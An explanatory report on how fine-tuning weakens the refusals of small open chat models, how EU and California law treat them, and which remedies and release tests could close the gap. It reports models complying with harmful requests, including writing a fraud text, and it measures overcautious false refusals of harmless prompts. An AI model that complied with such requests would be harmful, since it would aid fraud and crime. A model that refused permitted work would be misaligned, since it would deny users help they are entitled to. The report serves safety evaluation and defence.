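Many alterations are made for harmless purposes, and the experiments on harmless fine-tuning showed that these can also weaken refusals. A developer who adapts a model to a new task therefore needs safety results from before fine-tuning to compare with those from after. If the original developer never published any, a rate of 30% after fine-tuning could mean serious damage or no change.

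A developer can also examine the two risks separately. OpenAI had estimated the worst outcomes that could follow an open release of its gpt-oss models. It decided that those estimates also covered the gpt-oss-safeguard models, because it had fine-tuned these models without extra data on biology or cybersecurity. It then tested how the released versions responded to ordinary requests for forbidden content.

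### Do small models know too little to do harm?

This is the most serious reason because there is evidence for it. Wang and colleagues measured how well the models had written the answers that their classifier labelled harmful. They used three measures of variety (repetition, richness of vocabulary, and overlap between different answers) and three of fluency (perplexity, readability, and consistency from one sentence to the next).

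Most models in the less safe group were very repetitive. Their repetition rate, which measures how often the same word sequences recur, was above 0.4, and Dolly's was 0.8. The two larger comparison models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, stayed below 0.05. Repetitive answers often lack the details that someone planning harm would want, so Wang and colleagues concluded that small models' limited ability considerably reduces the practical danger.

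The models that comply most often with harmful requests tend to write worst, which is somewhat reassuring. A developer of a model like TinyLlama could fairly say that its 71% harmful-answer rate overstates the danger.

This evidence is limited because the measurements combine answers to direct requests with answers to adversarial prompts, which may confuse a weak model and worsen its writing. None of the six measures checks whether the information is correct, so a fluent answer could be useless, and a repetitive one could still contain a helpful sentence. The conclusion also doesn't apply to every small model. Llama 3.2 and the small DeepSeek-R1 models wrote readable, varied harmful answers, and in the survey they answered more than a fifth of direct requests harmfully.

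The argument's strength also depends on the kind of harm, and it is most convincing for tasks that take specialist knowledge. Someone who wants to attack a well-defended computer network needs accurate details, and a model that gets them wrong is of little use. Fraud can be much simpler. A scam text needs a believable prize and a request for bank details, and Zephyr wrote one that had both. In the survey's averages over all 12 test methods, small models were more likely to help with fraud and illegal activity than with most other kinds of harm.

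Harassment takes even less expertise. Repetition would be a serious flaw in instructions, but someone who wants to send fifty insults may not mind if they all sound alike. A small model can produce them at no cost and without a provider logging them. The survey has no category for harassment. The closest one, hate speech, was in its least susceptible group, with an average below 35%, so small models may refuse requests like these more often than requests for help with fraud. These averages don't measure how usable the scam messages or insults were, and the writing scores cover all the harmful answers together.

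Newer models weaken the argument further, because developers now train small models on far more text. Wang and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that training makes the best use of computing power at about 20 tokens per parameter. One example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. A small model can't store everything in its training text, but its size alone is no longer a good sign of how well it writes or how much it knows.

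A developer who gives this reason also has to do most of a safety test to support it. Showing that a model's harmful answers are useless requires giving it harmful requests, collecting the answers and reading them.

### A model tested for a use its developer advised against

OpenAI took a different approach with its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which are too large to count as small open chat models. It meant them to classify content and recommends the ordinary gpt-oss models for chat. But it still tested the safeguard models in chat before publishing them in October 2025, explaining that "since they are open models, it is possible for someone to use" them that way.

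OpenAI gave the models two sets of requests for forbidden content. The older set is fairly straightforward, and recent models get almost everything right on it. The newer one resembles real use more closely and consists largely of longer conversations. For each, a language model judged whether the answer was unsafe under OpenAI's policies. These are the shares of answers without unsafe content in the two categories closest to illegal advice:

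| Test and category | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Older set, non-violent wrongdoing | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Older set, violent wrongdoing | 100% | 100% |
| Newer set, non-violent wrongdoing | 65.6% | 58.5% |
| Newer set, violent wrongdoing | 74.4% | 65.7% |

On the older set, fine-tuning seems to have changed nothing. On the newer one, the share of unsafe answers rose from 34.4% to 41.5% for non-violent wrongdoing and from 25.6% to 34.3% for violent wrongdoing. OpenAI calls the declines in safety on this set minor, which understates changes of seven to nine percentage points. It doesn't give the number of conversations in each category, so readers can't calculate how much of the change might be due to chance. The safeguard model did better in other categories, including sexual content involving minors, where the share of safe answers rose from 86.6% to 96.7%.

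The newer set is hard by design, so these percentages aren't comparable with rates for single direct requests. It is more useful to compare the two developers' reasoning. Hugging Face left harmful requests for future work, even though it released its model for chat. OpenAI didn't want people to chat with its model but tested it in case they did. OpenAI has far more money and staff than the Zephyr team had, but its reasoning applies to any open model.

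### What does the law require?

Mamirov and colleagues add that documentation is thin partly because it is largely voluntary. For small open chat models, it is still mostly voluntary at the end of 2026, even in the European Union, where the AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models.

The first question under the Act is whether a small model counts as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally does if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The guidelines include a rule of thumb for estimating the number:

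$$C \approx 6\,P\,D$$

$C$ is the number of operations, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 600-million-parameter model mentioned above comes to $1.3\times10^{23}$ operations, which is above the threshold. Another of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so it comes to $7.5\times10^{22}$ and falls below. A very small model can therefore meet the criterion even when one six times its size does not. The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

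A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has four main duties. It must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation"
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

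Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model free of charge under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the architecture and usage. The model must also not pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. For most small open models, only the copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The exemption therefore removes the one duty that would have put any safety results on record, although even then only the authorities could have obtained them, on request.

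The reason given for the exemption is that a model is already transparent if its weights and architecture are public. Publishing them does let outsiders test the model, but nobody can tell from the weights how often it gives harmful answers, so someone has to run the test to find out.

Some small models with downloadable weights don't qualify, because the Commission doesn't consider a licence open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The developers of these models must document their evaluations. But the Act explicitly requires developers to evaluate a model and reduce its risks only if the model has systemic risk. It presumes such a risk when a model takes more than $10^{25}$ operations in training, although the Commission can also designate a model below that level.

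Rearranging the rule of thumb shows how far away the thresholds are for a model with 8 billion parameters, the largest size considered here:

| Operations | What the threshold means | Training text needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{23}$ | EU: normally a general-purpose model | 2.1 trillion tokens |
| $10^{25}$ | EU: presumed systemic risk | 208 trillion tokens |
| $10^{26}$ | California: one of two conditions for a large frontier developer | 2,083 trillion tokens |

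The largest training set among the Commission's examples has 36 trillion tokens, which is enough to easily exceed the first threshold but less than a fifth of what the second would require.

### Duties for people who fine-tune

Many small chat models are fine-tuned versions of another company's model. The Commission treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3\times10^{22}$.

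Zephyr was released before these rules applied, but it is a good illustration. The guidelines estimate computing from the number of processors $N$, the running time in seconds $L$, each processor's top speed $H$ and the share of that speed in actual use $U$. Tunstall and colleagues used 16 processors for up to about four hours per training run. With the speed and usage that the Commission assumes for the same type of processor in one of its own examples, one run comes to:

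$$N L H U = 16 \times 14{,}400 \times (3\times10^{14}) \times 0.5 \approx 3.5\times10^{19}$$

Two such runs, one for SFT and one for DPO, take about $7\times10^{19}$ operations in total. That is nearly 500 times below the fallback threshold, but it was enough to produce a model that answered most of HarmBench's standard requests. Compute is therefore a poor measure of how much fine-tuning can change a model's refusals.

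The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most people who fine-tune models will have no duties as providers. Those who cross the threshold only have to document their own changes and new training data. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, reads the guidelines as leaving responsibility with the original provider below the threshold, but suggests an exception when someone markets the modified model under their own name or trademark. The FAQ mentions no such exception, but it could matter for Zephyr-style models, which usually carry a new name. Even if a court accepted the exception, an open-source modifier would probably still be exempt from documenting any test results.

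### Enforcement, and the rules outside the model provisions

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Developers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. These powers give the existing duties more weight but don't create a duty to test small models.

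Other parts of the Act cover finished products instead of models. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A company that uses a small model to sort job applications would come under the stricter rules for high-risk systems. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

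The Omnibus also added a ban that comes closer to requiring a safeguard. Companies may not put a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it from creating sexual material involving children, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They had to comply by 2 December 2026. According to Mayer Brown, the ban covers images, video and audio. It therefore doesn't seem to apply to chat models that only produce text, or to requests for help with fraud or theft.

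California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is even less relevant to small models. Chae and colleagues explain that it requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Chae and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't cover most open-weight models, since only a few known models, all closed, have passed that compute threshold or seem likely to.

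## What would close the gap, and what would it cost?

A few hundred safety examples in the fine-tuning data seem to close most of the gap on plain harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. Too many of them make a model refuse harmless questions as well. Other methods preserve refusals during later fine-tuning, build caution into pretraining or add a second model as a filter, and they tend to take more resources. For a team like Zephyr's, testing whether a remedy worked would take only a few hours of reading and well under 1% of the computing used for fine-tuning.

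### Safety examples in the training data

Zephyr's developers thought adding harmful requests to their preference data would probably make the model safer. Shortly before Zephyr's release, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had tried much the same thing with supervised fine-tuning in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke bad answers, reworded them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, most of them refusals. They mixed 100 to 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned three base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on each mixture.

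Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores from an automatic judge started to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples, accuracy on the BoolQ reading questions went from 77.2% to 77.1%, and the AlpacaEval win rate went from 30.2% to 33.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

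The drawback was false refusals. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that look dangerous. A developer could add such requests with proper answers. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I…") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions, so the safety examples should include both.

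The number of safety examples a larger dataset needs is less clear. Bianchi and colleagues recommend about 3%, which would be 6,000 for Zephyr's 200,000 dialogues. A much smaller share probably fails. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) seem to have added only ten safety examples to about 50,000 from Alpaca. Llama 2 Chat trained on this mix failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests, compared with 87% without the ten examples.

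A few months after Zephyr's release, Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) adapted Anthropic's method to produce safety data with a small open model, without a cautious teacher model. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The rewritten answer can serve as an SFT example or as the preferred answer in a DPO pair, with the harmful original as the rejected one. Such pairs contrast refusal with compliance, as in the Hausa study, and a chat model with few safeguards readily produces the harmful answers.

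The team fine-tuned Mistral's base model on UltraChat and the new data, then tested it on ten harmful prompts, such as how to steal a neighbour's pet and what to lie about on a CV. The finished model avoided harmful content on all ten, and a comparison model without the new data did so on five. If the two were equally safe, a split this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but ten prompts are too few to show how often the finished model fails. Giving the comparison model a system prompt against illegal and offensive answers didn't help, as it then avoided harmful content on only four of the ten.

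Mixing in 15% of the new data raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38, probably because the rewritten answers came from a fairly strong chat model. But Hugging Face evaluated only helpfulness and the ten harmful prompts, so the effect on false refusals is unknown.

### The wording of the refusals

Developers can reduce false refusals without removing safety examples by changing how the refusals in them are written. Kim and Kim, whose work on refusals without stock phrases came up earlier, fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' set. They varied only the safety answers. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

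| Safety answers in the training data | Complied with AdvBench | Complied with MaliciousInstruct | Answered harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| Reasons, then stock phrase | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| Stock phrase only | 5% | 1% | 56% |
| Reasons only | 4% | 6% | 75% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 6% | 8% | 83% |

In the last row, an answer about forging banknotes would begin "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". According to Kim and Kim, a stock phrase follows every harmful request in the training data, so the model learns to connect the phrase with alarming words such as "shoot" or "blow up". A specific reason makes sense only for a request that is really harmful.

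Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 0% to 8% between the first row and the last, so Kim and Kim are a little generous in describing the two kinds of training as comparably safe. Most developers would still accept that increase, because the share of harmless prompts the model answered also rose by 34 percentage points. However, the model started out unusually cautious. Safety examples made up a fifth of its training data, far more than the 3% that Bianchi and colleagues recommend. A developer who uses fewer may have fewer false refusals to remove.

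General ability barely changed on average. Mistral's mean score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 47.7 with reasons only and 47.1 with reasons plus the stock phrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, the means were 53.3 and 54.1, but its MMLU score was almost six points lower with reasons only (46.5, compared with 52.3 with the phrase added). A developer who tries this should check the individual benchmarks.

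### SafeLoRA

Better training data can't protect a model from what other people do to it later. SafeLoRA is a repair for models that have lost refusals during LoRA fine-tuning, and it needs no extra data or training. Hsu and colleagues start from the idea that the difference between a chat model and its base model contains whatever alignment training added. For each layer, the method first computes that difference:

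$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

For Llama 2, $W_{\text{aligned}}$ would be the layer's parameters in the chat version and $W_{\text{unaligned}}$ those in the base version. The next step turns $V$ into a filter:

$$C = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

Here $V^{\top}$ is $V$ with rows and columns swapped, and $\lVert V\rVert_F$ measures its overall size. Multiplying a LoRA correction $\Delta W$ by $C$ keeps most of the parts that lie along directions in which alignment training changed the layer a lot, and shrinks the rest. The method then measures how much the filter would change the correction's direction:

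$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\,\Delta W\rVert_F}$$

A similarity of 1 means the filtered correction points the same way as the original. If the similarity falls below a threshold $\tau$, SafeLoRA replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\,\Delta W$ in that layer. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged, because filtering every layer would undo too much of what the model has learned. Hsu and colleagues filtered about 11% of the layers in Llama 2 and up to 35% in Llama 3.

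In the original tests, SafeLoRA reduced the rate at which Llama 2 Chat failed to refuse harmful requests after training on Alpaca from 87% to 7%, and raised its MT-Bench score from 5.06 to 5.62. The 87% comes from a search for refusal phrases, so it probably includes many harmless answers, but GPT-4's harmfulness ratings also fell sharply. Llama 3 had less to repair, since it failed to refuse only 7.3% of harmful requests after fine-tuning to summarise dialogues. SafeLoRA reduced this only to 7.0% and lowered the summary score from 49.0 to 47.6.

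Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the cost more thoroughly in 2026. They compared the most accurate checkpoint from ordinary LoRA with the most accurate one from SafeLoRA:

| Task and model | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| School maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
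| School maths, Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| School maths, Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Science, Llama-3.2-1B | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Science, Qwen3-4B | 75.3% | 76.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

On school maths, harmful answers fell in all four models, and the two Qwen models became more accurate. On science questions, both 8-billion-parameter models lost accuracy and gave more harmful answers. The smallest Llama lost eight points of accuracy, and its safety improved by a fairly small amount.

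The choice of checkpoint can reduce accuracy more than the method itself does. Choosing the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B for school maths instead of the most accurate one would reduce harmful answers from 3.2% to 2.5%, about 12 fewer among 1,840 prompts. It would also reduce accuracy from 67.8% to 49.7%.

SafeLoRA also needs an aligned reference model that is safe. *SafeMERGE* (2025), a study of a related method, reports that an off-the-shelf chat version of Qwen-2 wasn't a sufficient reference. The threshold also needed tuning, and the study tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. A model like Zephyr would differ from its base mostly through helpfulness training, so SafeLoRA would have few refusals to preserve.

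### Safety reflection in pretraining

Refusals might survive later fine-tuning better if the model learned about harm from the start of training. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. They inserted the label after each passage, and after unsafe passages they also added an end-of-text marker so that the model learns to stop there. They added the same labels to the SFT data, so the finished model regularly labels its own answer as it writes.

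They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens and compared it with one that had ordinary pretraining. Both then went through SFT on data that included safety examples. Both models had harmful-answer rates near zero on direct harmful requests, as did a third model from another project that had filtered and rewritten its pretraining data. Ordinary safety examples in SFT were therefore enough for direct requests. The advantage of safety reflection appeared under adversarial prompts and after further fine-tuning, including on harmless data.

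Li and colleagues also tested why filtering the pretraining data may not be enough. They built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, in which describing a drug's side effects is allowed but naming a drug that would cause a given injury is not. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on different versions of the text, taught them to refuse harmful questions and then fine-tuned them on harmless data:

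| Pretraining text | Harmful questions answered after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts added | 2.2% |

A model that has read that a drug causes heart failure can work out what to recommend to someone who wants to cause it. Removing every mention of dangerous effects almost completely prevented this, but cut the model's accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. With safety verdicts, it was 75%.

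The method requires a new pretraining run. Training a model with $P = 1.7$ billion parameters on $D = 100$ billion tokens takes about $10^{21}$ operations by the rule of thumb $6PD$, some 15 times as many as Zephyr's two rounds of fine-tuning. Commercial small models train on many times more text. Only a developer who pretrains a model can use the method, so a team that starts from another developer's base model, as Zephyr's did, has to rely on its fine-tuning data.

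### Guard models

An application developer might add a filter, known as a guard model. In August 2026 Mistral released one called Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters and downloadable weights. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Most guard models have a fixed list of hazards. Shieldstral instead takes a yes-or-no question in ordinary language, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", together with the text to check. It then computes a score from the two possible answers:

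$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's scores for the words "yes" and "no". The text counts as a violation if $s$ is above 0.5, though an operator can choose another threshold. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes about 54 million training examples, many of which pair the same text with different questions so that the model learns to tell similar policies apart.

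This design suits testing for illegal advice because an operator can ask, in separate queries, whether an answer helps the user break the law and whether it gives legal advice without suggesting a lawyer. A fixed category can easily merge the two. But Shieldstral may be less reliable on policies unlike those in its training data, where it trails two guard models that reason before they answer, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

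Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, reports that Shieldstral has an F1 score of 87.0% on answers to HarmBench requests. Llama Guard 4, which is four times as large, scores 82.8%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scores 88.2%. If false alarms and misses are equally common, an F1 score of 87% means Shieldstral misses 13% of harmful answers.

False alarms matter more in everyday use than on a benchmark, because most real requests are harmless. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and a guard catches 87 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would block 582 answers, of which 495 (85%) would be harmless. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more harmful answers through.

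None of this protects a person who downloads only the chat model, because its weights don't contain the guard. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that the company doesn't offer a hosted version of Shieldstral, so users have to run it themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar limit for GLM-5.2, a much larger open model. Its developer, Z.ai, can add safeguards to its own service, but they don't apply when somebody runs the weights on another machine.

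Adding Shieldstral to a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model would nearly triple the number of parameters a phone has to store. The guard model is easier to justify as a judge during testing, when the developer needs it only once.

### A minimum release test

Giving the same 890 prompts to the base, SFT and DPO models would have answered most of the open questions about Zephyr. The set would contain 640 harmful requests (SORRY-Bench's 440 and HarmBench's 200 standard ones) and XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. By the sample-size formula given earlier, 640 requests are almost enough to detect a rise in harmful answers from 10% to 15% between two checkpoints, and comparing the results prompt by prompt should make up the shortfall.

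The base model is mainly a control, because it may ramble instead of refusing. Its answers to the harmless prompts show how well it can respond at all. The comparison between SFT and DPO matters more. If harmful answers increase from SFT to DPO, that would suggest the preference data need more harmful requests with refusals as the preferred answers.

Each checkpoint answers every prompt once at temperature 0. The final model then answers everything five more times at 0.7:

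| Part of the test | Prompts | Checkpoints | Runs | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, temperature 0 | 640 | 3 | 1 | 1,920 |
| Harmless requests, temperature 0 | 250 | 3 | 1 | 750 |
| All requests, temperature 0.7 | 890 | 1 | 5 | 4,450 |
| **Total** | | | | **7,120** |

Two judges label every answer, which makes 14,240 verdicts. For the harmful requests, one judge should label compliance and the other harm. SORRY-Bench's judge could do the first and Llama Guard 3 the second, and both are free to download. For the harmless prompts, both judges should label refusals, so Shieldstral could replace Llama Guard.

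People then need to read 300 answers: fifty that the harm judge marked harmful and fifty that it marked safe at each of the three checkpoints. At a minute each, that takes five hours. The readers can correct the judge's rates and should quickly notice single-letter answers and misunderstandings. If a checkpoint has fewer than fifty answers marked harmful, they can read all of those.

The developer should publish each rate with its 95% interval and report illegal advice separately. The illegal-advice rate should be based on at least 200 prompts, combining SORRY-Bench's crimes-or-torts requests with HarmBench's requests about crime. With 200 prompts, a measured rate of 10% has an interval of 6% to 14%, which is precise enough to be useful. The developer should report results for SORRY-Bench's prompts about unqualified advice in their own row.

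The computing cost is small. At 512 tokens each, the 7,120 answers contain at most 3.6 million tokens. Generating a token takes about $2P$ operations, and two judges of similar size then have to read it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this comes to:

$$3 \times 2 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (3.6\times10^{6}) \approx 1.5\times10^{17}$$

That is about 0.2% of the operations in Zephyr's fine-tuning. Generating text uses processors less efficiently than training does, so the share of running time would be higher, but one data-centre processor should finish within a day. A team that can't afford the repeated runs could skip them and generate only 2,670 answers. Long conversations and other languages would need separate tests.

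### The safety card

Chae and colleagues, who audited the 500 model cards, propose a standard safety card that could include such results. It has a line for the response to a "direct harmful instruction", with a 95% refusal rate as the example entry. Other fields record the number of prompts, the judge and the date. Developers can tick boxes to show that they evaluated the model after distillation or preference tuning, compared it with the base model and checked for a loss of safety.

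A ticked box shows that someone ran a test but not what the result was. A developer whose harmful-answer rate doubled after DPO could truthfully tick every box. The card makes benchmark results optional and has no field for false refusals, so a model that refuses everything could look ideal. It also has no field for confidence intervals, though a reader can work them out from the number of prompts. A 95% refusal rate from 640 prompts has an interval of roughly 93% to 97%, while the same rate from 20 prompts is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%.

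The section on "legal & financial advice" covers only unqualified advice, with boxes for whether the model adds disclaimers and refers users to professionals. Help with tax evasion or fraud would have to go under harmful instructions in general, so a developer who uses the card should add a line for illegal advice.

The card is better than the release test at recording where a model's behaviour came from. One section covers which other models generated the training data or rated the answers, and whether those models influenced refusals. On Zephyr's card, this section would have named GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and ideally mentioned that the team had filtered out cautious answers.

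Chae and colleagues expect critics to object that disclosure is a burden and that few people read it. They reply that model cards are for developers, who can use the information better than consumers reading a privacy notice can. They also accept that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the platforms that host the models. Publishing the prompts and raw answers along with the rates would make such checks much easier, although the developer might need to withhold the most dangerous answers.

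The card also includes an instruction for anyone who fine-tunes the model not to copy the original results, which apply to one release only. Chae and colleagues recommend at least a spot check after any further training. For a small fine-tuned model, running the 890 prompts at temperature 0 would be a reasonable spot check if the original developer has published results for the same prompts.
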